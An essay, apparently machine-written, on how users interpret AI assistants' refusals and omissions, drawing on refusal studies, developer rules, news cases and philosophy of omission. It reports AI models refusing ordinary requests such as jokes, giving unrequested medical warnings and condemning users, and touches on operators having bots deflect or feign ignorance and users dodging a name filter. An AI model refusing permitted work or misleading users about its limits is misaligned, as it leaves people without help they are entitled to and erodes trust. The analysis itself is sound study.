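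That shorter reply is true, but the user may well misread it. If the assistant seems competent and willing, the user can reason, as the patient did about the list of treatments, that there is probably no fixed maximum because the assistant would obviously have mentioned one. A user with less faith in the assistant may decide that it doesn't know, as Grice's traveller in France did about her companion. A user who isn't thinking about what a full answer would contain may not notice the gap, as the research on omission neglect would predict. Only someone who knows that assistants hold back medical figures is likely to guess that this one did so.

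A notice such as "I can't give specific doses" doesn't establish that the assistant knows the doses, or that they would be dangerous for this user to have. A user may also take the notice as a complete list of what is missing, and so trust the rest of the reply more than they would have without it.

One reason to keep quiet about an omission is that a notice can show someone with bad intentions which details matter. GPT-5's list revealed little because it repeated what the user had asked for, but naming a step the user hadn't thought of would be a hint. The assistant can avoid most of this risk by saying it has left out some details for safety reasons, without saying which.

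Even that vague notice would help the person with the painkiller, because they would know there is something to ask a pharmacist about. Without it, they would first have to suspect that the reply left something out and then press the assistant for the figure. Most of Bitterly and Schweitzer's sellers didn't repeat their question when the buyer failed to answer it, even though the question was specific and they had money at stake.

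## What users conclude when an AI assistant refuses

A woman with a cold asks an AI assistant whether she can take a cold remedy with her usual painkiller, and it replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Unlike a user who gets a quietly shortened answer, she knows that something is missing, but she doesn't know why. When a colleague declines to discuss the new manager, the person asking can consider the colleague's tone, face and what they know of her job. The woman has only one sentence, and "can't" could mean that the assistant lacks the information, lacks some ability or has instructions not to answer.

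On Swanson's account of omissions, a hearer learns mostly by asking why the speaker held back. The woman can choose among at least six explanations, and her choice affects what she does next.

| She supposes that the assistant... | What she would probably do next | What she would conclude about the two medicines |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't know the answer | Ask a pharmacist, and rely on the assistant less for questions about medicines | Nothing, or that the question is a hard one |
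| can't do something the answer requires, such as reading her photo of the packet | Type out the ingredients and ask again | Nothing |
| has rules against answering | Look it up, or try another assistant | Nothing, if the rules cover all medicines |
| considers the request wrong | Defend the question, or drop it in embarrassment | Little, except perhaps that people misuse one of them |
| suspects her of planning to harm someone | Explain why she is asking, or hide it next time | That they could do harm in some dose |
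| is holding back an answer that is dangerous or embarrassing | Avoid taking them together | That the combination is harmful |

A refusal can suggest that the answer is embarrassing when such an answer is easy to imagine. If a user asks whether the assistant's developer has ever leaked customers' conversations and the assistant refuses to answer, she might well conclude that the developer has, and search the news.

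More than one explanation for a refusal can be true, since a company may forbid an answer because it is dangerous. Choosing the wrong explanation can matter a good deal. Suppose a user asks whether she can take two medicines together, and the assistant declines to answer. If she wrongly concludes that the assistant doesn't know, she asks a pharmacist and loses ten minutes. If she wrongly concludes that the combination is harmful, she goes without a remedy she could have taken. If she decides that the refusal is only a company rule and the combination is probably fine, she may take two products that contain the same painkiller.

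Earlier replies can help her work out why the assistant refused. If it told her a minute ago that she could take the cold remedy with her hay fever tablets, it evidently has no rule against discussing medicines, so its refusal to answer about the painkiller suggests a problem with the painkiller.

### The reasons that assistants give

An assistant can remove some of this uncertainty by giving a reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified the reasons that 16 models gave. They sent every model the same 200 harmful prompts, 132 from a safety benchmark and 68 from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. In 77 per cent of the 3,200 cases, the model replied without doing what the prompt asked. Of these replies:

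- 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, such as harm, illegality or the wrongness of the request;
- 23 per cent gave no reason;
- 6 per cent cited the model's rules, guidelines or programming;
- 1 per cent said that the model was unable to do it.

Li and colleagues distinguished between policy reasons, which attribute a refusal to an outside authority (for example, by citing guidelines), and ethical reasons, which present the objection as the model's own (for example, by calling the request harmful). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92 per cent of its own. Two older Llama models usually gave no reason either, which the researchers think may reflect cruder safety training.

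The ethical category combines reasons about the answer, such as "That could seriously injure someone", with reasons about the request, such as "That would be wrong", though users would draw different conclusions from them. The researchers coded separately for replies that condemned the request and found them common. Even among refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm, which had the lowest rate of any group of harms, around 40 per cent condemned what the user had asked for. The researchers contrast this with clinical guidance, which recommends a nonjudgmental attitude.

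The models also did little to soften their refusals. Ninety per cent were explicit and none hedged. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4 per cent. The models more often tried to be useful, offering to help with something else in 55 per cent of refusals and supplying a safer alternative in 39 per cent.

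Some replies strongly implied that users were under suspicion. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues coded this recommendation as sympathy, but argue that it also implies something is wrong with the user, who may feel condemned and dispute the refusal. That risk seems worth taking with such a prompt, but the same recommendation would be much harder to justify if a crime novelist had asked a milder question.

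Another model, GPT-5.5, classified the replies and agreed with the human coders about the reason in 72 of 77 test cases, so the broad proportions are probably reliable. But they describe replies to harmful prompts, and the mix could be quite different for ordinary questions about cold remedies. Li and colleagues also did not test how users understood the replies. A user who reads "That would be unsafe" may believe it or decide that the company fears a lawsuit.

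### Refusals for lack of information

The most detailed user study concerns the first explanation in the table, that the assistant doesn't know. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, on subjects such as health, law and geography, and had them judge an AI system's reply to each question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance, but a typing animation led participants to believe they were live.

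The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 120. One group received nine correct answers and nine plausible but false ones (hallucinations). Two groups received two refusals, eight correct answers and eight false ones. The other two received four refusals, seven correct answers and seven false ones. For one group in each pair, the system said only that it was unable to answer the question. For the other, it added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

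Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

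People preferred a false answer to a refusal even though they could tell, to some extent, that the false answers were less accurate. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when there were only two, but with four the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Even two refusals with reasons slightly lowered the average rating across all 18 replies, which was 3.21 in that group and 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

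These are measures of satisfaction, but the researchers also tested whether refusals changed how reliable the remaining answers seemed. Participants rated the accuracy of the answers about the same in all five groups, and thought the system equally confident in them. They could have concluded that a system that refuses when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer, just as a colleague who admits when she doesn't know is easier to believe when she says she does. Four refusals didn't make the other answers seem less accurate, either.

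The participants were right to draw no conclusion, because the researchers had spread the refusals evenly over the questions and made half of the answers false in every group. The participants didn't learn this until the end, but they may have noticed enough doubtful answers to conclude that the system wasn't cautious. The experiment shows that a few refusals don't by themselves convince people that a system is careful. It doesn't show whether people would notice if a system answered only when it was likely to be right.

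Participants also estimated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how confident the AI was "about its answer". Their estimates were about 46 points lower for refusals than for answers, and adding a reason to the refusal made no reliable difference. Perhaps they already took a bare refusal to mean that the system didn't know, so being told that it lacked information added little. But the question is awkward for refusals, which contain no answer, and some participants may have estimated how sure the system was about refusing. Nahar and colleagues interpret the ratings in both ways.

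At the end, participants rated how far they agreed with general statements about AI refusals. "I see it as a sign of failure" averaged 2.99 and "I see it as a sign of integrity" averaged 3.03, both near the middle of the scale. Responses to both varied widely, so participants probably disagreed with each other a good deal rather than being generally indifferent. Participants who had been given reasons for the refusals viewed AI refusals less negatively afterwards.

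Some of that disagreement may come from personality. The researchers measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, which is the wish for a definite answer and dislike of ambiguity. On a five-point scale, high scorers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did, while the others showed no significant preference. High scorers were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so they may be the people refusals would protect most.

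All the refusals in this study concerned missing or conflicting information, and the researchers left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. A reply like "I found conflicting information" gives the user no reason to feel accused or suspect that the system is hiding something. So the results probably don't extend to the ethical refusals that Li and colleagues found to be common.

### Disliking a refusal and explaining it

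Other studies have compared refusals on ethical or policy grounds with refusals for lack of ability. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) reports one experiment on each kind, comparing baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated styles of refusal. Participants found the baseline, a brief refusal without a reason, more frustrating than the other styles and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style. These ratings describe how participants received the refusals and don't measure what they thought had caused them.

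In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) found that people disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones. He analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, read replies from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 per cent and ethical refusals 8 per cent. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4 per cent.

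Pasch suggests that a technical refusal looks like an ordinary limit, whereas an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement on the user's intentions. This is plausible, but the two kinds of refusal followed different prompts. A request for today's gold price may get a technical refusal, and a question about how to hack a computer may get an ethical one, so the users may also have differed in what they wanted and how patient they were. Pasch acknowledges that users' choices between replies can't show the reasons for their preferences.

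Many of the users who disliked ethical refusals had good reason to think the model had misjudged them. An OpenAI moderation tool did not flag 70 per cent of the prompts that received an ethical refusal. These unflagged prompts included requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat at video games. Ethical refusals won 7 per cent of comparisons after unflagged prompts and 11 per cent after flagged ones. Longer ethical refusals did better, as did those whose wording was closer to the prompt.

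Unlike the woman with the cold, the website's users could also compare two replies. If one model refused and the other answered, they could see that the question had an answer and that at least one company was willing to supply it. An unnecessary rule was then a more plausible explanation for the refusal than ignorance. Someone who sees only one reply can't make that comparison without trying another assistant, so people may judge refusals less harshly elsewhere than on the website.

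Zheng and colleagues, who found that partial compliance was the best-received way of declining, came closer to testing whether the fairness of a refusal matters. Each of the 480 participants had eight exchanges with chatbots, and the researchers assigned a motive before each one. For example, a participant might make the same request for classic jokes either to compile a light-hearted book or to turn the jokes against a group of people.

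Participants' motives made almost no difference to how they rated the replies. According to the researchers, ratings depended most on whether a reply matched what users expected. People liked full answers best whatever their motive. Among the refusals, a flat "I can't answer that" did worst on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Explaining the refusal worked slightly better than redirecting the user, particularly in making the system seem open about its decisions. A closer look at the refusals, however, showed that people with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to being refused than people with a harmless one.

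When the chatbot refused, participants with a harmless motive could conclude that it had misjudged the request, while those with a harmful motive could conclude that it had judged correctly. Motive barely affected satisfaction ratings overall, so the ratings are a poor guide to what people think a refusal means. But the participants were only playing roles, and the researchers couldn't check how closely they followed them.

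Zheng and colleagues did find one sign that refusals change beliefs. The kind of reply participants received strongly predicted what they considered ethically appropriate, even allowing for their motive. The researchers take this to mean that a model's behaviour shapes users' ethical judgements. If so, the woman with the cold might conclude that she shouldn't have asked about medicines. But people may also call a reply inappropriate just because they didn't like it.

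### Reasons that users gave in interviews

People who have been refused in real conversations describe a wider range of explanations. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used AI systems for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. The interviews show that users take refusals to be about themselves as well as about the system. They can't show how common any explanation is, and people in distress may read more into a refusal than someone asking about geography.

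Tang and colleagues observe that users often didn't take a refusal's wording literally, but looked to it for signs of whether they were at fault. One woman felt ashamed when a refusal suggested that she had brought up something inappropriate, and she said that many users feel shamed and blamed by refusals. She preferred the wording on Replika, an AI companion app, which apologised and said it was still learning how to talk about the topic.

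Replika's wording is kinder because it blames the system, but it could mislead. If a rule caused the refusal, the app would be wrongly telling users that it lacked the skill to answer, and they might check back in a month instead of asking somebody else. An assistant can avoid blaming users without claiming ignorance, for instance by saying that its rules on the subject are broad and also block many harmless questions.

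Another user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired now that he was older. The system gave a standard warning that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He hadn't asked for advice, and the reply made him feel that the system was no longer on his side. He also began to worry about what "they" would do with the information, although the system had said nothing about monitoring or his motives.

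A third user had been thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the system told her it couldn't break curses for her. She found such replies insulting and blamed Western assumptions built into the system. She described blunt refusals as "corporate" and clearly different from the voice she had been talking to. A fourth felt "kind of betrayed" when a system refused to help during an online argument, despite knowing it was a machine with safety rules. People who know why a system probably refused can still react as they would to a friend's refusal.

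One of the professionals said users might also conclude that the assistant doesn't want to help, an explanation that isn't in the table. She thought someone who already felt hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean that even the AI had turned them away. This is a clinician's prediction, not a report from a user, but it is consistent with what one user said about feeling he was losing a friend. A person who believes the assistant doesn't want to help has little reason to rephrase the question or try another assistant, and may stop asking for help altogether.

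Suspicion, blame and rejection all concern the user's standing with the system or its owner. The users in these interviews mostly wanted support or conversation, so they seldom wondered about a particular fact after a refusal.

### What users believe about the withheld answer

Nahar and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Pasch didn't ask users to guess what the assistant would have told them if it had answered, so we can't tell from their results whether the woman with the cold would now think the two medicines are more dangerous.

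An experiment could measure this directly by adapting the number game, in which receivers guessed a number after a blank report. Participants would estimate how likely two medicines were to be harmful together, read a reply, and then estimate again. Some would read a bare refusal, others a refusal that cited a rule against discussing any medicines, and others a message that the connection had failed. Like the computer glitch in the dating experiment, the failed connection would show how much estimates change without a refusal. If estimates changed more after the bare refusal, participants would be treating it as evidence about the medicines.

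The result would probably depend on the reason given. In the general-knowledge experiment, a refusal without a reason seemed to suggest that the system didn't know, which gives a user little reason to change her estimate. Refusing for an ethical reason implies that there is something to withhold. If someone asks whether two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and the assistant replies that it can't help because the information could be used to hurt people, that reply nearly confirms that they do.

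Most harmful prompts ask for instructions, and an ethical refusal reveals much less about instructions than about facts. Someone who asks how to make a poison and is told that this would be dangerous already knew that poison is dangerous, and still doesn't know how to make it. But an assistant that uses the same ethical wording to refuse a request for a fact can reveal that fact.

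## Who is speaking when software declines

When a colleague won't discuss the new manager, the asker may not know her reasons but at least knows whose reasons to look for. The woman with the cold doesn't know even that. The sentence on her screen, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", could have come about in at least four ways:

- The company that developed the model trained it to decline questions like hers.
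- An operator, meaning a company that builds a product on someone else's model, instructed it to stay off the subject of medicines.
- A separate filter, which checks requests and replies, blocked the answer.
- Something went wrong, and the system mistook an ordinary question for a dangerous one.

In the first two cases somebody decided that the assistant should decline, but in the last nobody did. A filter falls in between, because whoever built it may never have thought about questions like hers. Li and colleagues ran into filters in about 2 per cent of their 3,200 test cases, where an error appeared instead of a reply. They called this a "maximally bare refusal" because it wasn't even in the model's voice, and left those cases out of their analysis. The user of a finished product may see the same apology whatever the cause.

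Grice's theory requires a speaker, because all three of his conditions for an implicature refer to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise distinguishes implicating, which is a way of expressing a belief, from inferring, which is a way of acquiring one. The woman's inference, however sensible, can't by itself make the refusal implicate anything.

In *Against Theory* (1982), the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a walker who finds a verse of Wordsworth in the sand, then sees a wave recede and leave the next verse. They argued that if the walker decides the waves made the marks by accident, he should conclude that the marks only resemble words. They thought that whether computers can speak depends on whether they can have intentions. An assistant's refusal is less clear-cut than the beach example, because people chose how the assistant should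 refuse and can change it.

### The company as the speaker

A company that records "Our offices are closed until Monday" is speaking to its callers, even though nobody is on the line. Some software refusals work in much the same way. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave and gives sample replies. If someone asks how to grow more of a dangerous pathogen, the approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that." When a model gives that reply to that request, OpenAI intended it to do so and intended the user to understand that no help is coming, which is close to speaker meaning.

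The company can mean something by the refusal without having thought about this particular user, just as whoever put up a "No smoking" sign meant something without thinking of each smoker. But what the company considered limits what it can mean. Someone who writes a general rule can mean that the service doesn't discuss medicines, but not that this cold remedy is dangerous with this painkiller, unless he had that pair in mind. So if the woman takes the company to be speaking, she should usually hear the refusal as a statement about the service, not a warning about her medicines.

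Companies also don't always get the behaviour they intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior", but the Spec says that the models in use don't yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against published specifications of this kind. The most faithful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, with lower marks on political manipulation and regulated advice. Those models are old now, and the averages cover far more than refusals, but they show why a user can't simply infer what a developer wanted from what its assistant did.

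Operators add a further difficulty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want customers to know. The company instructs Fred to say it doesn't know or to deflect lightly. If a customer asks about the model, OpenAI permits Fred to reply, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred," but warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. The customer sees only Fred, but if anybody is misleading the customer here, it is surely the operator, who wanted the false belief and arranged for it.

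OpenAI says that when a user insists its assistant take a side in a debate, the assistant should remind them that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's view. This is reasonable, since the company can hardly hold every opinion users get from its models. But it means the company is the speaker for some replies and not others, and users have to work out which.

### The system as if it were a speaker

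When an assistant refuses, most users ask what it intends, much as they would with a person, rather than tracing the refusal back to a company. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer does well to assume that it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it.

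The approach often works for refusals too. The woman who noticed that the assistant had readily discussed hay fever tablets could treat it as having a reason to hold back about the painkiller, and test the idea with another question. She can do this without settling whether the assistant really has reasons, as long as its behaviour follows a pattern that reasons would explain.

Linguistic convention also helps a user interpret software's replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature distinguishes what a speaker implicates from what a sentence implicates. "Some athletes smoke" keeps its usual implicature, that not all do, even when a particular speaker doesn't mean it, and nobody fully understands "some" without knowing this. So if an assistant replies "Some cold remedies contain paracetamol", a user who concludes that others don't is reading English correctly, whether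 or not there is a mind behind the sentence. This helps little with refusals. "I can't help with that" customarily conveys that no help is coming, but it has no customary implicature about why, which is what the user wants to know.

Critics of the as-if approach think it credits the machine with too much. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that people find coherent meaning in a language model's text because they assume an intention to communicate that isn't there. Companies have since trained assistants to work toward users' goals through long tasks, which makes it less obvious that nothing in them resembles an intention. Whether the resemblance is close enough for speaker meaning is still disputed.

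That dispute matters to a user only when the refusal comes from somewhere other than the model. If a filter blocked the answer, the model's apparent reasons had nothing to do with it. Asking the assistant "Why won't you tell me?" may then mislead the user further, because the model may have no information about what the filter did and still produce a fluent explanation.

### The refusal as evidence

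The remaining answer is that a refusal is evidence of how somebody built the system, as spots are evidence of measles. This answer covers all four origins, because a likelihood ratio doesn't require a speaker. A purely random fault gives the user no evidence about the two medicines, just as the computer glitch gave readers no evidence about the lost dating answers.

Treating refusals as evidence also guards against the easy mistake of reading too much into screenshots of software used by millions. Suppose an unbiased assistant is given matched pairs of political questions and, purely through error, treats the two questions differently in one pair out of a thousand. Someone who tries a single pair and finds a difference has some evidence of bias. But if 5,000 people each try a different pair, about five will find a difference, and theirs are the screenshots everyone else sees. Those screenshots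 are weaker evidence for viewers than for the people who took them, unless the viewers also know how many others tried and found nothing.

This answer is weak because it leaves out responsibility. A company, unlike measles, can mislead people by leaving its refusals unchanged after learning that they give users a false idea. Grice's condition for an implicature required only that the speaker be willing to let the hearer draw the conclusion. A company that knows what users are concluding, and could easily correct it, begins to meet that condition even if it intended nothing when it built the system. So a refusal can start out as mere evidence and become closer to a statement once the company has heard the complaints.

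### Three refusals that made the news

Around the start of December 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Its replies broke off where the name should have appeared, with an error message that it was unable to produce a response. People tried to get around this with riddles and codes. Many guessed that David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the banking family, had asked for his name to be removed, but he told the Guardian that he had not. Others suggested that the cause was a privacy claim under European law, or confusion with a militant who had used the name as an alias.

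OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake and restored it, but didn't explain why the tool had flagged it. Other names also stopped ChatGPT, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made up damaging claims about both men, so a list of names that had caused trouble is a plausible explanation.

Users who treated the failure as evidence were right that some special mechanism was involved, since a language model that can write "David" and "Mayer" separately doesn't fail on the two together by chance. But they were wrong to infer a motive from the mechanism. A request from a rich man, a legal complaint and a clumsy entry on a list would all have produced the same broken reply, so the reply couldn't show which was the cause. According to OpenAI, the company had decided to block certain names but had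 not decided to block this one, so it was hardly saying anything about David Mayer.

In September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, videos showed people asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why they should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it couldn't provide content promoting a particular party or candidate. When they asked the same about Kamala Harris, it gave reasons and praised her record. Many viewers, including Republican politicians, inferred from the two responses that Amazon favoured Harris. Amazon called the difference an error and said it had fixed it quickly.

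According to press accounts of what Amazon later told congressional staff, its employees had written fixed replies to such questions about Trump and Joe Biden but not about Harris, who had replaced Biden as the candidate only that summer. If so, Amazon intended the refusal that caused the outrage, and the mistake was the answer about Harris. A listener who heard only the reply about Trump would have understood it as intended, as a rule against campaigning for any candidate. Alongside the answer about Harris, the same words seemed to mean that Amazon wouldn't campaign for Trump.

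Amazon was, on almost any view, the speaker of the refusal, but viewers objected to a contrast that nobody seems to have composed. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to identify the speaker behind each refusal separately. The viewers' objection was reasonable, because a deliberate preference would have produced the same contrast, and a missing entry on a list of candidates is hard to imagine from outside the company.

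In 2025 The Verge reported that Google was showing no AI summary for searches about whether Trump had signs of dementia. Users saw a notice that a summary was not available, although comparable searches about Biden could produce one. Google still returned ordinary links, so it was withholding only its own summary. Observers suspected that the company was protecting the president or protecting itself from him. Google responded that its AI features don't appear for every search.

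Google's reply was true, but it left open whether anyone had chosen to exclude this search. Nobody outside Google has established the cause. An automatic system may have judged the subject too risky, employees may have blocked it by hand, or a rule covering the health of all politicians may have worked unevenly. It is hard to tell which from the missing summary. But a person was behind Google's statement, so Grice's reasoning applies to it in full. If the exclusion was an accident, the company had good reason to say so, as OpenAI and Amazon did, which makes its general reply somewhat suspicious. This isn't proof that the exclusion was deliberate, because a large company may routinely refuse to discuss individual searches, and Google may not have looked into this one.

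### What developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how openly their models should decline. OpenAI sets out its rules most fully in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec. By default, the assistant must not withhold information when doing so would materially change the user's understanding, which OpenAI calls lying by omission. It also may not "quietly apply" somebody's instructions in a way that would mislead the user, unless those instructions are explicitly confidential.

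OpenAI gives the example of an operator that allows only metric units and a user who asks how far away the sun is in miles. The approved reply begins "I can't answer in miles" and then gives the distance as about 150 million kilometres. OpenAI counts leaving out those opening words as a violation, because the user wouldn't learn that something prevented an answer in miles. It also rejects a flat refusal as unhelpful.

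The user should learn that something has constrained the reply, but often won't learn who constrained it. The assistant may acknowledge a conflict in broad terms without mentioning its instructions or hinting that hidden messages exist. For example, a recipe app's assistant, asked about sports news, replies that its expertise is in cooking. The model behind the app could probably say something about sport, but the operator doesn't want it to, and the reply presents that preference as a limit of the assistant's expertise.

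Where local law forces a model to leave out more than the Model Spec does, OpenAI requires each reply to indicate what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. A user in such a country is entitled to a fuller explanation than a customer of the recipe app.

The Model Spec also covers refusals on political subjects, under the heading "No topic is off limits". OpenAI says there that refusing to discuss a polarising event is a form of agenda, because the refusal implicitly endorses the prevailing account. If a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the assistant may not reply that the subject is outside its scope, or describe the square's history without mentioning the massacre. OpenAI thus accepts that users will draw political conclusions from a refusal, whether or not the company intended them.

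These rules have exceptions. When even a refusal would confirm a dangerous fact, such as the recipe for a chemical weapon, the assistant should answer as though it didn't know. OpenAI calls such replies lies of omission and expects them to be extremely rare. Still, a user can't be certain that "I'm not aware of that" is true. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 edition added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

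Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rewritten in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a transparent conscientious objector. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should make clear that it is declining, and it shouldn't pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort. Operators can restrict what Claude discusses, but whatever their instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

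That last rule matters more to the woman with the cold than an explanation would, because it is enough to send her to a pharmacist. But both documents mainly govern what the model writes. A filter that overrides the model, as one apparently did with the name David Mayer, follows neither document unless the company designs its error messages to the same standard.

### "I can't", "I won't" and "I'm not permitted to"

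The wording of a refusal commits somebody to a claim about the reason for it. Li and colleagues, drawing on older work about excuses, add that the wording also assigns responsibility, since a speaker who claims to be unable to help takes the blame, while one who objects on moral grounds puts it on the person who asked.

"I can't" is the hardest to interpret, because English uses it for rules as well as abilities. A shop assistant who says "I can't give you a refund" means that a rule forbids it. When a model could produce an answer but a rule forbids it, "I can't" is false as a claim about ability and true as a claim about the rule. It is also truer of the assistant than of the company, which could change the rule. OpenAI uses "can't" in its sample replies for copyrighted lyrics, bomb instructions and distances in miles. For a photograph of a blurred pill bottle, it approves "I can't quite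 make out the label", followed by a request for the medicine's name, and rejects "I can't answer that". With the approved wording, the assistant identifies a specific obstacle that the user can remove.

An assistant that says "I'm not permitted to" commits itself to the claim that a rule exists and that somebody made it. It also suggests that it could otherwise help. OpenAI approves of a shop's assistant explaining that it isn't authorised to give refunds and that staff in the store must approve them, which tells the customer whom to ask. The wording is strange if the company is the speaker, since the company would be citing a rule it had imposed on itself. It makes more sense if the assistant is something like an employee.

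When a user asks why the assistant won't help write erotica, OpenAI's approved reply cites the company's policy. The replies OpenAI rejects include a bare refusal and a long argument that the restriction is good. In that example, OpenAI wants the assistant to present the rule as the company's. The models that Li and colleagues tested seldom did this, although the requests in those tests were more plainly harmful.

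"I won't" implies that the speaker has decided not to help. This is more candid than suggesting that help is impossible, but if the assistant can't make decisions, the words are either false or shorthand for "the company has decided that I won't". If it can, "I won't" may be the most accurate of the three wordings for a model that has learned to object to a request and isn't following a specific rule. Anthropic's comparison with a conscientious objector fits this wording, since an objector acts on his own convictions. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused the question about stabbing, it replied that it "cannot and will not" give instructions. "Will not" makes "cannot" look like emphasis, since there is little point in refusing to do something one is unable to do.

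None of these wordings suits a fault, which involves neither a rule nor a decision. When the name David Mayer came up, ChatGPT displayed a message saying only that it was unable to produce a response, which was literally true. Users who had learned to read "can't" as "mustn't" tried to find out who had forbidden it.

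## Whether saying nothing counts as doing something

When an assistant declines with "I can't", a user can ask whether that is true, but silence contains no claim to check. Suppose the new manager is a bully, the colleague says nothing when someone asks about him, and the asker joins the team expecting it to go well. If the asker complains later, the colleague can reply that she didn't do anything. She would be assuming that saying nothing isn't an act, and that people are less responsible for what they fail to do than for what they do.

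### What makes something left undone an omission

When the colleague keeps quiet about the manager, she also doesn't sing or warn strangers in Peru. In *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, Bernstein counts all of these as omissions because she uses the word for any action or event that doesn't occur. She notes that one could instead reserve it for intentional failures. But that would exclude a colleague who meant to mention the bullying and forgot, and the asker might reasonably blame her too.

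In his book *Omissions* (2014), the philosopher Randolph Clarke holds that a person omits to do something only if some "norm, standard, or ideal" calls for it, according to Nelkin and Rickless's review of the same title. In Clarke's main example, he promises his wife to buy milk on the way home, gets distracted and drives past the shop. Because of the promise, he has omitted to buy milk, but the other drivers who passed the shop have not.

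Omitting to do something also requires being able to do it. If Clarke had forgotten the milk on a day when his car battery was dead, he would have failed to go to the shop, but he wouldn't have omitted to go. Similarly, a colleague who has never met the manager can't omit to assess him. An asker who wrongly makes the competence assumption will mistake the colleague's ignorance for an omission.

Clarke thinks a person can intentionally omit to do something without intending not to do it. It is enough that some relevant intention leads them to behave in a way that is incompatible with doing it. The colleague might decide to say only pleasant things at work, and so intentionally leave out the bullying without thinking "I won't mention the bullying." Being glad that the subject hasn't come up would not be enough.

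Clarke's test differs from Schegloff's, which concerned what people expect to hear. A question usually creates both an expectation and a mild norm, but either can exist without the other. A nosy neighbour may expect to hear about a divorce that nobody is obliged to discuss with him, and police may expect answers from a suspect who has a right to silence. A house buyer may not know that the seller should have mentioned the damp, and so notice nothing missing, but the seller has still omitted something.

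Clarke accepts that the boundary is vague. He doesn't say, for instance, whether someone who breaks a habit has omitted anything. Nelkin and Rickless think that moral and legal questions may need a sharper concept. Habit matters in conversation. If the colleague has praised every previous manager and says nothing about this one, people will notice, even though she never owed anyone praise.

Clarke also argues that most omissions are absences, so when he fails to buy milk, there is no thing that is his failure. He makes an exception for cases such as a child holding still, where refraining is itself an act. On this view, a colleague who deliberately keeps quiet about the bullying does something, while one who forgets to mention it doesn't. Nelkin and Rickless suspect that it would be more consistent to treat all omissions as absences. This dispute does little to excuse the first colleague,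 because her decision to keep quiet is an event even if her silence is only an absence, and the asker can blame her for that decision.

### The plant that nobody watered

The colleague might concede that she omitted something but deny that the omission had any effect, since the manager did the bullying. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a plant. In McGrath's (2002) version, in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Most people would say that his failure caused its death. They wouldn't say the same of Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, although he didn't water it either.

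A natural test for causation is to ask whether the plant would have lived if the person had acted. It would have lived if either Barry or Carlos had watered it. So by this test, Carlos's failure to water it also caused its death, as did everyone else's. Only Barry had promised to water it, but it is hard to see how a promise could make a physical difference to a plant. We therefore seem forced to accept either that omissions never cause anything or that they cause far more than we usually suppose.

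Some philosophers accept one of these conclusions and try to explain why it sounds wrong. David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett suggested that Carlos's failure is a cause but isn't worth mentioning, which resembles Grice's explanation of why people leave true things unsaid. McGrath replies that if someone asked Alice, she would sincerely deny that Carlos had caused the death. Helen Beebee holds that omissions can explain events but never cause them, and that people confuse the two. On her account, though, Carlos's failure should explain the death just as well as Barry's does, so people ought to mistake his failure for a cause too.

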